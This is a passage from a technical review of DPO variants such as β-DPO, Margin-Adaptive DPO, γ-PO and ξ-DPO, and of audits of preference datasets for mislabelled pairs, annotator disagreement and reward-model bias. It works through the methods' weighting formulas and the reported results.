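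Suppose the running mean of the reward gap is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. A pair with a gap of 1 has a relative weight of 1. Pairs with gaps of +7 and −5 are both three standard deviations from the mean, so both get a relative weight of $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011, even though the first may be redundant and the second may be mislabelled.

A pair's chance of staying in the batch differs from its weight. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a pair at the mean stays about 94% of the time and a pair three standard deviations away about 3% of the time. The filter removes 20% of every batch, but fewer than 5% of such gaps lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. At least three-quarters of the removed pairs are therefore within two standard deviations and are hardly outliers.

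In the same example, β changes modestly. The average of 64 gaps with a spread of 2 rarely differs from the mean by more than 0.5, so with α at 0.6, β would normally stay between 0.07 and 0.13.

The filter also becomes useful only once training has spread the implicit gaps out. At the first step every gap is zero, so all pairs have the same weight and the filter drops pairs at random. Wu and colleagues train for a single epoch, so the model computes each pair's gap before training on that pair. This is an advantage because it amounts to held-out scoring. But the model has learned very little when the filter processes the early batches, so a flipped label there will probably get through, and the pair doesn't come up again.

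The filter is symmetric, but dropping the pair at −5 removes about a thousand times as much gradient weight from the update as dropping the pair at +7. Dropping the pair at +7 hardly changes the update directly, though it changes the average gap if the method computes $\overline{M}$ after filtering, as the order of steps in the published algorithm suggests. It also saves little computing time, since the model has to process both responses to find the gap.

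### How much each part helps

Wu and colleagues tested the filter and the changing β separately on Anthropic HH. The table gives the win rates.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19% | 51.51% |
| DPO with the filter only | 29.03% | 53.42% |
| DPO with dynamic β only | 27.15% | 55.19% |
| β-DPO (both) | 30.18% | 57.07% |

For the larger model, the filter adds 1.9 points, the dynamic β adds 3.7, and the two together add 5.6. The improvement of more than 10% in the paper's summary is relative to DPO's 51.51%. For the smaller model, the filter helps more than the dynamic β. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models have less capacity, so they need more help from filtering.

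The gain from filtering is small and calls for some caution. The win rates come from a subset of the test set, and if that subset had 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be 2.2 points. The filter helped more on the Reddit TL;DR summaries, which Wu and colleagues think are noisier. β-DPO was also much less sensitive to the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of 1, DPO's win rate on summaries fell to 25%, while β-DPO's was 54%.

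Results on AlpacaEval 2 were more mixed. For Llama-3-8B, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.44% to 43.38% and the raw win rate from 37.38% to 38.21%. For Mistral-7B, it raised the length-controlled rate from 20.98% to 23.56% but lowered the raw rate from 21.60% to 20.42%.

Another experiment mixed high-gap pairs into Anthropic HH in different proportions. It also compared the batch-level rule with one that gives each pair its own β, using $M_i$ instead of the batch average.

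| Share of high-gap pairs | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.17% | 29.15% |
| A separate β for each pair | 49.18% | 16.82% |
| One β for each batch | 57.68% | 34.92% |

The batch-level rule also beat DPO when high-gap pairs made up 20% and 30% of the data. But its win rate still fell by almost 23 points as their share rose from 10% to 40%, so the method only partly makes up for poor data. Because none of these mixtures contained deliberately flipped labels, the experiment tests β-DPO on pairs that are too easy and provides little evidence about label errors.

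Wu and colleagues blame the poor results of the pair-level rule on extreme values of β, and show that the rule widens the distribution of gaps. A more specific problem may be that the formula makes β negative for any pair whose gap is more than $1/\alpha$ below the mean. In the example with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, setting α to 0.6 makes β negative for every pair with a gap below −0.67, about a fifth of the data. A negative β reverses the direction of training, so unless the code prevents this, the model would learn the opposite of those labels.

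The pair-level rule also did badly when the reward gaps came from a separate reward model, ArmoRM. The test used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 53.70%. The batch-level rule raised it to 54.86%, and the pair-level rule lowered it to 49.05%.

### Removing only one end

The β-DPO paper comes closest to testing the wrong-direction tail when it compares three simpler filters. Wu and colleagues sorted the pairs in each batch by gradient and removed 20% of them. "Filter Head" removed the top 20%, "Filter Tail" the bottom 20%, and the third filter 10% from each end. Filter Head gave the highest win rate. They say this is because the pairs it removes have the smallest discrepancies between the two responses and are especially prone to flipped labels.

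The paper doesn't specify whether "smallest" means closest to zero or most negative. The second reading is much more likely, because the gradient weight in DPO rises as the gap falls, so the pairs with the largest gradients should mostly have the most negative gaps. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread of 2, about 31% of gaps are negative, and the top 20% of pairs by gradient weight have gaps below −0.7. Pairs with gaps near zero would be in the top 20% only if few gaps were negative. The pairs with the largest gradients won't exactly match those with the most negative gaps, since the full gradient also depends on the text of the responses.

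If this reading is right, the result favours an asymmetric filter, because removing pairs only from the wrong-direction side helped more than splitting the same number of removals between both sides, as β-DPO's own filter roughly does. This doesn't show that most of the removed labels were wrong. In the earlier example with a perfect scorer and a 10% flip rate, 28% of the pairs with gaps below 0 had flipped labels, as did 44% of those with gaps below −1. Removing the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps would put the cutoff between −1 and 0, and so remove more intended labels than flipped ones. The model could still benefit, because pairs with such large gradients strongly influence training whether or not their labels are correct.

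Wu and colleagues' filter leaves a suspected outlier pair out of one update but does not relabel it, either by swapping its two responses or by sending it back to an annotator.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much data to remove. The main text defines ρ as the share of each batch that the filter keeps, and sets it to 0.8. The appendix calls ρ the filtering ratio and reports results for values from 0.1 to 0.5. The best value is 0.3 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.5 for Pythia-410M, from which the paper concludes that smaller models may need stricter filtering. This conclusion makes sense only if ρ here means the share removed. The best filter for the larger model would then discard 30% of each batch, rather than the default 20%.

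### Objections from Margin-Adaptive DPO

The main objections to β-DPO in *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) are that it applies one compromise β to a batch containing both easy and hard pairs, that its formula can produce a negative β, and that its filter throws away pairs that may still be useful.

The first and third objections follow from the design. Two pairs in the same batch get the same β even if one has a gap of +5 and the other a gap of −3. As the calculation above shows, most discarded pairs are probably fairly ordinary.

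A negative β is less of a danger than the objection suggests, at least with large batches. β becomes negative only if the batch average falls more than $1/\alpha$ below the running mean. With 64 pairs, a standard deviation of 2 and α at 0.6, the average would have to fall nearly seven standard errors. But in Rho's runs, each device processed two pairs at a time, and an average over only two pairs would fall that far about 12% of the time.

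An ablation by Wu and colleagues also suggests that their code keeps β positive, although the paper doesn't mention this. They replaced the running mean $M_0$ with fixed values from 0 to 10. At the first step every gap is zero, so with $M_0$ fixed at 10 and α at 0.6, the formula gives a β of −0.5. The resulting model had a win rate of almost 57%, close to the 57.07% for the running mean. It could hardly have done so well if a negative β had reversed the preferences during training.

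### How Margin-Adaptive DPO weights pairs

Rho first trains a separate reward model on the preference data and uses it to compute an explicit gap $M$ for every pair. This gap stays fixed. The method then runs DPO with a constant β and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

$$w(M) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sigma\big(c(|M|)\,M\big)}{\sigma(M)} & \text{if } M > -\tau, \\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } M \le -\tau. \end{cases}$$

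The threshold τ separates small gaps from large ones. The coefficient $c$ is close to a maximum $c_{\max}$, which is above 1, when the gap is near zero. It equals 1 when $|M|=\tau$ and falls towards a minimum $c_{\min}$, which is below 1, for larger gaps:

$$c(u) = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(u-\tau)}},$$

where λ controls how abruptly $c$ changes around the threshold. For pairs with small gaps, the weighting is meant to make the model learn a gap of $c\,M$ instead of $M$, which exaggerates subtle preferences.

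The table shows the resulting weights for $c_{\max}=4$, $\tau=7$, $c_{\min}=0$ and $\lambda=1$. Rho uses the first two values in one experiment and the last two in a proof.

| Gap from the reward model | Weight on the pair's loss |
|---|---|
| −8 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.0001 |
| −3 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 1.34 |
| +3 | 1.05 |
| +8 | 0.97 |
| +10 | 0.66 |

Rho describes the method as preserving all the data, amplifying hard pairs and damping easy ones. With these settings, its largest effect is to almost eliminate pairs with gaps between −6 and −1, so in effect it filters out moderately negative gaps. A pair with a small positive gap gains at most about 40% in weight. The method therefore exaggerates a close preference mainly by giving little weight to labels that contradict the reward model.

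Pairs with the most negative gaps, which are likely label errors under the two-tailed reading, keep their full weight to avoid numerical instability. Without the special case for $M \le -\tau$, the weight at a gap of −10 would be about 7,500, and a few such pairs could ruin the training run. Rho notes that these pairs may be mislabelled and returns them to the ordinary DPO loss. But setting their weight to zero would also have prevented the instability, and it would fit that suspicion better.

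The special case also has a side effect on very easy pairs. If the true gap between two responses is 10, nearly all annotators would pick the better one, and the method gives those labels a weight of 0.66. The few who pick the worse one produce a gap of −10, which gets a weight of 1. Balancing the two gives a target gap of 9.6, so the method barely reduces the gap. Without the special case, the target would be 0.65. Rho describes the weight on easy pairs as small, but the formula never gives a positive gap a weight below one half.

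### What the Margin-Adaptive DPO experiments found

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs from Reddit TL;DR and compared the methods on 1,000 held-out posts by net win rate, which is wins minus losses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed.

Margin-Adaptive DPO had a net win rate of 31% to 35% against DPO and 2.2% to 11.3% against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is at most about 3 points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO could be chance, but the largest probably isn't. β-DPO must also be much better than DPO on this dataset, because it comes close to a method that leads DPO by more than 30 points.

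An ablation compared each version with the untrained Qwen model. DPO had a net win rate of 42% to 45%. Damping only the large gaps raised this to 48–52%, and changing only the small gaps raised it to 80–83%. When Rho compared the full method with the version that changes only small gaps, the two were about equal at most temperatures, but the full method led by 5.2% when the model always picked its most likely next word.

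So almost all of the improvement came from pairs with gaps between −τ and +τ. Given the weights above, much of it may come from ignoring labels that moderately contradict the reward model. But the ablation changed positive and negative gaps together, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of giving extra weight to pairs where the reward model and the label agree.

Rho also ran a stress test in which he inverted the labels of 30% of the training pairs, all of which had gaps above τ. The gradients grew by orders of magnitude without the special case, but stayed about as stable as in DPO with it. The test measured only the size of the gradients, and a model with stable gradients can still learn the wrong preference. DPO itself gives these inverted pairs a large weight.

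A theoretical guarantee also bounds how much errors in the reward model can change the training loss, but the bound contains a factor of about $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. A gap of 10 requires $R$ to be at least 5, which makes the factor at least about 485 million. The guarantee is therefore of little use for pairs with extreme gaps.

### γ-PO raises the target for large gaps

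Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, take almost the opposite view of close pairs. They regard a small gap as a sign of an ambiguous and possibly noisy label, and a large one as a sign of a confident label. Their method, γ-PO, gives each pair a target margin $\gamma_i$ that its gap should exceed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\gamma\text{-PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(M_i-\gamma_i)\big].$$

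SimPO already uses a target margin, but the same one, $\gamma_0$, for every pair. γ-PO divides a fixed total among the pairs. It chooses the division that makes the loss as small as possible, with a penalty of strength τ for unequal shares. (This τ is unrelated to the threshold in Margin-Adaptive DPO.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\gamma_i \propto \exp\big(-k\,\sigma(\gamma_i-M_i)\big),$$

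where $k$ shrinks as τ grows. Raising the target adds very little loss to a pair whose gap is already large, so these pairs get the highest targets. The exponent always lies between $-k$ and 0, which keeps the targets within a limited range. Sun and colleagues plot them and find the same S-shaped rise with the gap.

The gradient weight is now $\sigma(\gamma_i-M_i)$, so a higher target gives a pair more weight. Suppose the standard target is 1, and γ-PO lowers it to 0.5 for pairs with small or negative gaps and raises it to 1.5 for pairs with large positive gaps.

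| Gap | Weight with a target of 1 | Weight with the adjusted target |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| +5 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

The weight of the pair at +5 rises by more than half but remains tiny. The weight of the pair at −5 is practically unchanged, because the sigmoid is already flat there. γ-PO therefore gives almost no protection against a label error with a very negative gap, and mainly reduces the influence of close pairs.

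Sun and colleagues also claim that γ-PO amounts to label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. Label smoothing means training as if each label were right only with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Their formula for ε doesn't support this claim. When the gap is positive, ε has the same sign as $\gamma_i-\gamma_0$, the adjusted target minus the standard one. For a pair with a gap of 1, a standard target of 1 and an adjusted target of 0.9, ε is −0.03, which can't be a probability. The derivation also assumes that the change in the target is much smaller than the gap, which excludes the pairs with gaps closest to zero.

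For their experiments, Sun and colleagues generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. The table gives the average of three win rates for each version based on DPO, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark of 500 harder prompts.

| Base model | DPO | β-DPO | γ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
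| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.9 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 41.6 | 45.7 |

γ-DPO beats β-DPO on three of the four models, and clearly on two. In all four cases both methods do better than DPO.

Sun and colleagues tested robustness by randomly flipping 10% or 20% of the labels and training Mistral-7B with SimPO-based versions of the methods. With 20% flipped, γ-SimPO's average score fell by 4.3 points, from 29.0 to 24.7. β-SimPO fell by 3.3 points, from 27.7 to 24.4, and plain SimPO fell by 3.8, from 26.9 to 23.1. γ-SimPO still scored highest, but its lead was smaller. The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 alone is about 1.4 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods by robustness, and they do not suggest that γ-PO is especially robust to flipped labels.

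### ξ-DPO stops at a chosen gap

Fan and colleagues start from a different observation, that a larger β in SimPO acts as an implicit filter on pairs with large positive gaps. The gradient on a pair is $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. With $\gamma=0$, raising β from 5 to 10 reduces the gradient from 0.38 to 0.07 at $d=0.5$. At $d=-0.5$, the same change increases it from 4.6 to 9.9, so a larger β also puts more weight on pairs with negative gaps.

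They use this to explain why β-DPO benefits from a larger β on high-gap data. It also shows that β-DPO's filter and its β adjustment can work against each other. In a batch with large gaps, the filter tends to drop pairs from the wrong-direction tail, but the higher β strengthens the effect of any that remain.

ξ-DPO replaces β and γ with a single target ξ. It divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities, $a_w$ and $a_l$, by the size of their sum, and trains on a squared error:

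$$m = \frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-m)^2\big].$$

The ratio $m$ always lies between −1 and 1. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero, so a pair almost stops influencing the model once $m$ exceeds the target ξ. Below ξ, a pair's influence grows in proportion to its distance from ξ. In one Llama-3 dataset, ξ is 0.35 and the lowest 1% of pairs start below −0.51. Ignoring differences in the denominator, a pair at −0.51 has about two and a half times the influence of a pair at zero.

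Fan and colleagues call pairs with very negative gaps the most problematic and warn that they can disrupt training. Yet their loss updates the model most strongly on these pairs, on the assumption that the model has the order wrong. This is right for a hard pair that is correctly labeled, but harmful when the label is wrong.

Their data give the assumption some support. SimPO and ξ-DPO have no reference model, so a pair has a nonzero gap before training begins. The median of these initial gaps is 0.00 in all four datasets, so the untrained model assigns a higher likelihood to the rejected response in about half of the pairs. Reward models supplied the labels, and it is unlikely that half of the labels are wrong. A negative initial gap mostly reflects which wording the model is more likely to produce, and is very weak evidence of a label error.

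Fan and colleagues set ξ to a high percentile of the initial gaps. They use the 95th for what they call low-gap datasets, whose labels come from a strong reward model, and the 99.9th for high-gap datasets, whose labels come from a weaker one. These names don't match their measurements very well, since the 95th percentile is 0.23 in the high-gap Mistral dataset but 0.35 and 0.28 in the two low-gap ones. Still, using the 99.9th percentile on the low-gap Llama-3 dataset cut the length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 19.2%.

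With the recommended percentiles, ξ-DPO beat SimPO on all four datasets, for example by 33.2% to 30.2% with Mistral-7B and by 75.4% to 72.4% with Gemma-2-9B. The two were almost level, at 69.0% and 68.7%, on a test of writing database queries, where a program can check the answers. Fan and colleagues did not test β-DPO, Margin-Adaptive DPO or γ-PO on these benchmarks.

One ablation bears on whether pairs with large positive gaps are uninformative. Replacing LeakyReLU with a version that gives pairs above ξ exactly zero gradient left the win rate almost unchanged, at 57.2%, so the small gradient LeakyReLU keeps for those pairs added almost nothing. Removing LeakyReLU altogether lowered the win rate to 21.7%, because the squared error then pulls large gaps back down to ξ and the model unlearns correct preferences.

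### More weight for large gaps, or less?

The four methods treat extreme pairs as follows.

| Method | Very negative gap | Gap near zero | Very positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Mostly dropped | Mostly kept | Mostly dropped |
| Margin-Adaptive DPO | Ordinary DPO weight | More weight if slightly positive, much less if negative | Slightly less weight |
| γ-PO | Lower target, almost the same weight | Lower target, less weight | Higher target, more weight |
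| ξ-DPO | Strongest push | Moderate push | Almost no push |

Rho, Fan and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues want pairs with large positive gaps to count for less, while Sun and colleagues want them to count for more. Like γ-PO, the method in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives such pairs more influence. It collects judgements about which of two preferences is stronger and uses them to give stronger preferences larger margins.

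The four methods differ less in how they treat large gaps than they appear to. γ-PO raises the target for a pair at +5, but the pair's gradient weight in the example above was still only 0.029, compared with 0.62 for a pair at zero. All four methods give easy pairs little influence once their gaps are large. The ablations by Rho and by Fan and colleagues also suggest that damping these pairs slightly more or less has little effect.

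Large target margins can do more harm on close pairs than on high-gap pairs. When Fan and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on Anthropic HH, raising the target from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%. On the artificial high-gap data, the same change moved the win rate only from 30.2% to 31.5%. These results support the lower targets that γ-PO sets for close pairs.

Rho's Margin-Adaptive DPO amplifies the preference on a close pair, while γ-PO, from Sun and colleagues, weakens it. This may be partly because they get the gap from different models. Rho uses a reward model trained on nearly 100,000 human labels, so its estimate for a close pair may be more reliable than the single label on that pair. γ-PO uses the model being trained, which can't provide such an informed estimate early on. Both methods, however, reduce a label's influence when the gap is slightly negative.

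The methods differ most in how they treat the wrong-direction tail, where the experiments are least informative. β-DPO drops these pairs, ξ-DPO updates most strongly on them, and the other two treat them roughly as DPO does. Each method still beats its own baseline in most tests, because each also treats many ordinary pairs differently. Filter Head and Filter Tail are the only variants in these studies that removed pairs from one end of the distribution at a time.

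## What audits of existing datasets find

β-DPO and its relatives drop or reweight pairs that nobody has reread. An audit scores a released dataset, counts the pairs whose labels contradict the scores, and tries to explain them. In most of the datasets below, the scorer contradicts between a fifth and a third of the labels. Some of these labels are errors. But people with different tastes, labels based on different criteria and faulty scorers also produce negative gaps, and the audits only partly separate these causes.

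### Five public datasets and one reward model

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five datasets that developers often use for DPO with FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each dataset with and without the pairs whose labels disagreed with the FsfairX scores. The last column shows how much removing those pairs changed the average score on 14 benchmarks.

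| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Scorer prefers the rejected response | Change after removal (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixture of datasets | 20–30% | +1.0, +0.9 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Mixture of datasets | 20–30% | +0.9, +0.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 ratings | About 25% | +1.5, +0.7 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | Human ratings | 20–30% | +0.9, +1.5 |
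| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs inserted on purpose | Less often | +0.5, +0.7 |

In TuluDPO alone, FsfairX contradicts roughly 55,000 to 82,000 labels. But ordinary noise could produce a rate this high, since even the perfect scorer in the earlier example contradicted 28% of the labels.

Tied scores are another source of contradictions in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 often gave two responses the same score, and the choice between them was then arbitrary. These labels contain no information, so we should expect any scorer to contradict about half of them. FsfairX was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so the 25% rate may be too low, and held-out scoring could find more contradictions.

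Djuhera and colleagues also had a language model sort the prompts into 12 types of task. Most types contained a noticeable share of contradicted labels. Code was the clearest exception, and they suggest this is because a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse response easier to recognise.

Code-Preference-Pairs is also unusual because its labels are largely correct by construction. Each rejected response is the chosen code with bugs added, so a strongly negative gap would usually be the scorer's error. The low rate of contradictions suggests that FsfairX is good at identifying the better code. However, the chosen versions also contain explanatory comments that the rejected ones lack, so FsfairX may partly be rewarding the comments. Its accuracy on code is also weak evidence about its accuracy on advice or creative writing.

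The audit provides less evidence about prompts. Djuhera and colleagues found that chosen responses get higher rewards when the prompt is clear and specific, and infer that better prompts lead to larger reward gaps. But rejected responses also get higher rewards on such prompts, and the comparison of chosen and rejected rewards includes only pairs where FsfairX scores the chosen response higher. It therefore can't show whether negative gaps are more common with vague prompts.

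Removing the contradicted pairs helped in all ten comparisons. This is good evidence that the filter is useful, although no control removed the same number of pairs at random. It is much weaker evidence that the removed labels were wrong, because the cut-off was zero and the filter also removed every pair whose reward gap only slightly contradicted its label.

The same filter alone did not produce a good mixture of the five datasets. With Llama, a mixture selected only by this filter scored 51.7, below the 54.0 for unfiltered TuluDPO. The full recipe, UltraMix, also selects for clear prompts, high rewards and a balance of tasks, and it scored 56.0. Removing the reward filter from UltraMix lowered its score to 52.9.

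A further experiment used HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of human preferences. Keeping only the pairs above the 60th percentile of the reward gap lowered Llama's average by about one point, while removing only the pairs with negative gaps raised it slightly. The first filter kept 40% of the data, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the drop.

### How the Alignment Data Map flags labels

*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* plots each prompt in a dataset as a point, with the average score of its responses on the vertical axis and the variance of those scores on the horizontal axis. In the main version, the score measures how close a response is in meaning to an answer written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

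With two responses, the variance equals $M^2/4$, so pairs with gaps of −6 and +6 have the same horizontal position, and the map can't distinguish the two tails. Researchers can draw the map before anyone has labelled the data, which makes it useful for choosing what to label, but finding wrong labels requires another step.

That step compares the scores $s_i$ with the dataset's own ratings $y_i$ by cosine similarity:

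$$S = \frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}.$$

A low value marks the ratings as suspect. One flagged prompt from UltraFeedback asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard* and requests only a short answer. One response is "LaVern Baker", which matches the reference answer. Another answers "Cher" and then adds an unrelated question about a poem. GPT-4 had given the Cher response an average of 3.25 and the Baker response 2.75, so a pair made from the two would label the wrong answer as chosen. This looks like a real label error, and the new scores reverse the order, with 0.22 for the Cher response and 1.0 for the Baker response.

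The formula is a poor detector of reversed labels, though. The ratings are all positive, and so are typical scores, so the cosine similarity stays fairly high even when the order is wrong. For example, if two responses have ratings of 4 and 3 but scores of 0.6 and 0.8, the order is reversed, but the similarity is still 0.96. If the ratings are 4.1 and 4.0 and the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, the order is right, but the similarity is only 0.84. The method would therefore flag the correct label first.

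The same thing happens in the *Overboard* example, where the similarity across all four responses is 0.67. Swapping the ratings GPT-4 gave Cher and LaVern Baker would rank the right answer first but raise the similarity only to 0.73. The flag mostly picks up scores that vary much more than the ratings do. This may also explain why *Alignment Data Map* finds many suspect labels among high-variance prompts, a pattern it takes as a sign of labelling problems.

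To test the flags, the researchers took the 1% of prompts with the lowest similarity, roughly 200, and trained Llama-3-8B on them, once with the original ratings and once with preferences derived from the new scores. The new preferences did better on six of eight measures, but the differences were small and inconsistent. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, they raised the win rate from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO and lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO. Each change is about five verdicts out of 160. Among the 1% of prompts with the highest similarity, where the labels should be reliable, switching between the two sets of preferences still changed the MT-Bench win rate by up to 1.9 points.

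In a separate check, the scores agreed with about 68% of the human labels on 5,200 pairs. On the rest, training on the scores again gave slightly better results than training on the human labels, for example a win rate of 31.9% against 28.1% on MT-Bench. However, GPT-4o both wrote the reference answers and judged the trained models. Labels that favour responses resembling GPT-4o's may produce a model that GPT-4o prefers, even if the people who chose otherwise had good reasons.

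The map did better for selecting data. With DPO and Llama-3-8B, the third of UltraFeedback with the highest variance gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 8.6%, against 13.5% for a random third and 17.7% for the third with low variance and a high average. This supports the idea that prompts with an obvious winner are less useful for training, but average quality also matters, since low-variance prompts with a low average gave only 11.6%. On the human-labelled pairs, all the selections scored between 4.3% and 5.0%.

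### When people want different things

Annotators would stand by some of the labels that contradict a scorer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that kept each annotator's judgements: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

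They then read samples of divided pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, with some pairs allowed more than one. The table gives the most common causes that occurred in both datasets, with their example prompts.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | Whether gold or silver is better for a gift necklace, answered in 356 words or 53 |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Two comparisons of Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot, one a numbered list and one with headings |
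| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | "Pretend you are a postgresql server", answered with a self-description or with a command prompt |
| Taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | A mathematical question about finding a generator |

Someone who wants a quick recommendation and someone who wants to compare the options could choose different answers about the necklace, and neither would change their choice on review. In the pairs where a response contains errors, however, an annotator who overlooked a false statement might well change the label.

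Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors. The causes they assigned to the disagreements only partly support this. They inferred these causes by reading the prompts and responses, and none of their ten categories covers an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. If someone had misclicked on the necklace pair, the difference in length would still have been the obvious explanation. When three of the researchers independently sorted 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes (a kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

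Even so, divided pairs could account for many negative gaps. If all the divided pairs in MultiPref split three to one and a developer kept one randomly chosen label for each, about 10% of all the labels would contradict the majority, as many as a flip rate of 10% would produce. Djuhera and colleagues audited the usual release of HelpSteer2, which excludes pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly. FsfairX still contradicted 20–30% of the remaining labels. Most of the reward gaps in the dataset were close to zero, so many of the contradicted labels probably came from pairs of responses that were similar in quality.

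Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models can give large gaps to pairs on which annotators are divided, so an auditor can't reliably avoid these pairs by looking only at the tail. They trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The average absolute gap was 1.57 on pairs where the annotators agreed and 1.22 on divided pairs. It was 1.34 where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions and 0.86 where most annotators had called a tie. The gap on a divided pair is negative if the recorded label comes from an annotator who preferred the response the model scored lower.

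One proposal is to train reward models on every annotator's label and have them predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. This made the models better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, raising AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An auditor could use such a model to set aside the pairs annotators disagreed on before looking for label errors.

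### When the label follows another criterion

The same annotator can also prefer different responses depending on the standard they apply. In one MultiPref pair, the user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other explains that physical discipline isn't acceptable. If the annotator chose the second response for safety, a scorer that mainly rewards following instructions would give the pair a negative gap.

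GPT-4 rated each response in UltraFeedback on four criteria, so we can see where the criteria favor different responses. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 30% of the dataset's samples contain an explicit conflict between preferences. They attribute these conflicts mainly to poor data rather than to real trade-offs between the criteria, but their evidence for this is weak, because a response can be more honest and less helpful without any rating being wrong.

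To study the effect on training, they built datasets in which each label follows a single criterion. For each pair, a reward model for each of the other criteria then estimates the reward gap between the two responses, which is positive if that criterion supports the label and negative if it opposes it. The method scales each gap, limits it to between −1 and +1 so that one extreme gap can't dominate, and adds the results. With four criteria, the sum runs from −3, where the other three clearly oppose the label, to +3, where they clearly support it.

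Llama-3.1-8B did best when trained on the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest sums. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.1%, compared with 21.1% for all the pairs and 19.6% for a random 30%. Training on the pairs with the lowest sums left the model worse than before preference training. A test on data from Taobao Live, a live-shopping service, showed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means equal to the starting model, the model trained on the pairs with the highest sums scored 1.43, and the one trained on the pairs with the lowest sums scored 0.48.

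This result matters for the wrong-direction tail because a pair can harm training even if its label is correct. An honesty label may correctly record which response is more honest but still push the model towards a response that is worse overall. So an improvement after removing pairs with negative gaps doesn't prove that their labels were wrong. The result also counts against treating every pair with strong support as uninformative, although the top 30% extends well beyond the extreme tail.

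### When the scorer is misled

Reward models tend to favour longer responses regardless of quality. Suppose a reward model added a hundredth of a point for every word. The two necklace answers differ by 303 words, so the longer one would score about 3 points higher if the two were otherwise equal. If an annotator preferred the shorter answer, the gap would be about −3, and a filter might remove a sensible label.

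Zhang, Liu and colleagues try to correct for length in two ways. They balance the reward models' training data between pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. They also subtract a penalty, $\rho$ times the difference in length, from the reward gap. Because they subtract it both in the training loss and when they later score the pairs, a flexible enough reward model can learn to add back exactly what the penalty removes, which would leave the final gap as biased as before. The penalty still seems to help, because the selected data gave worse results when they set $\rho$ to zero, and also when they removed both corrections.

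False statements can mislead a scorer too. In the *Overboard* example, GPT-4 rated "Cher" above the right answer, "LaVern Baker". GPT-4 supplied the label in that case, but if a person had chosen "LaVern Baker" and GPT-4 had audited the choice, the same ratings would have produced a negative gap on a correct label. The fluent but false explanation of US elections in Bai and colleagues' tests misled reward models in the same way.

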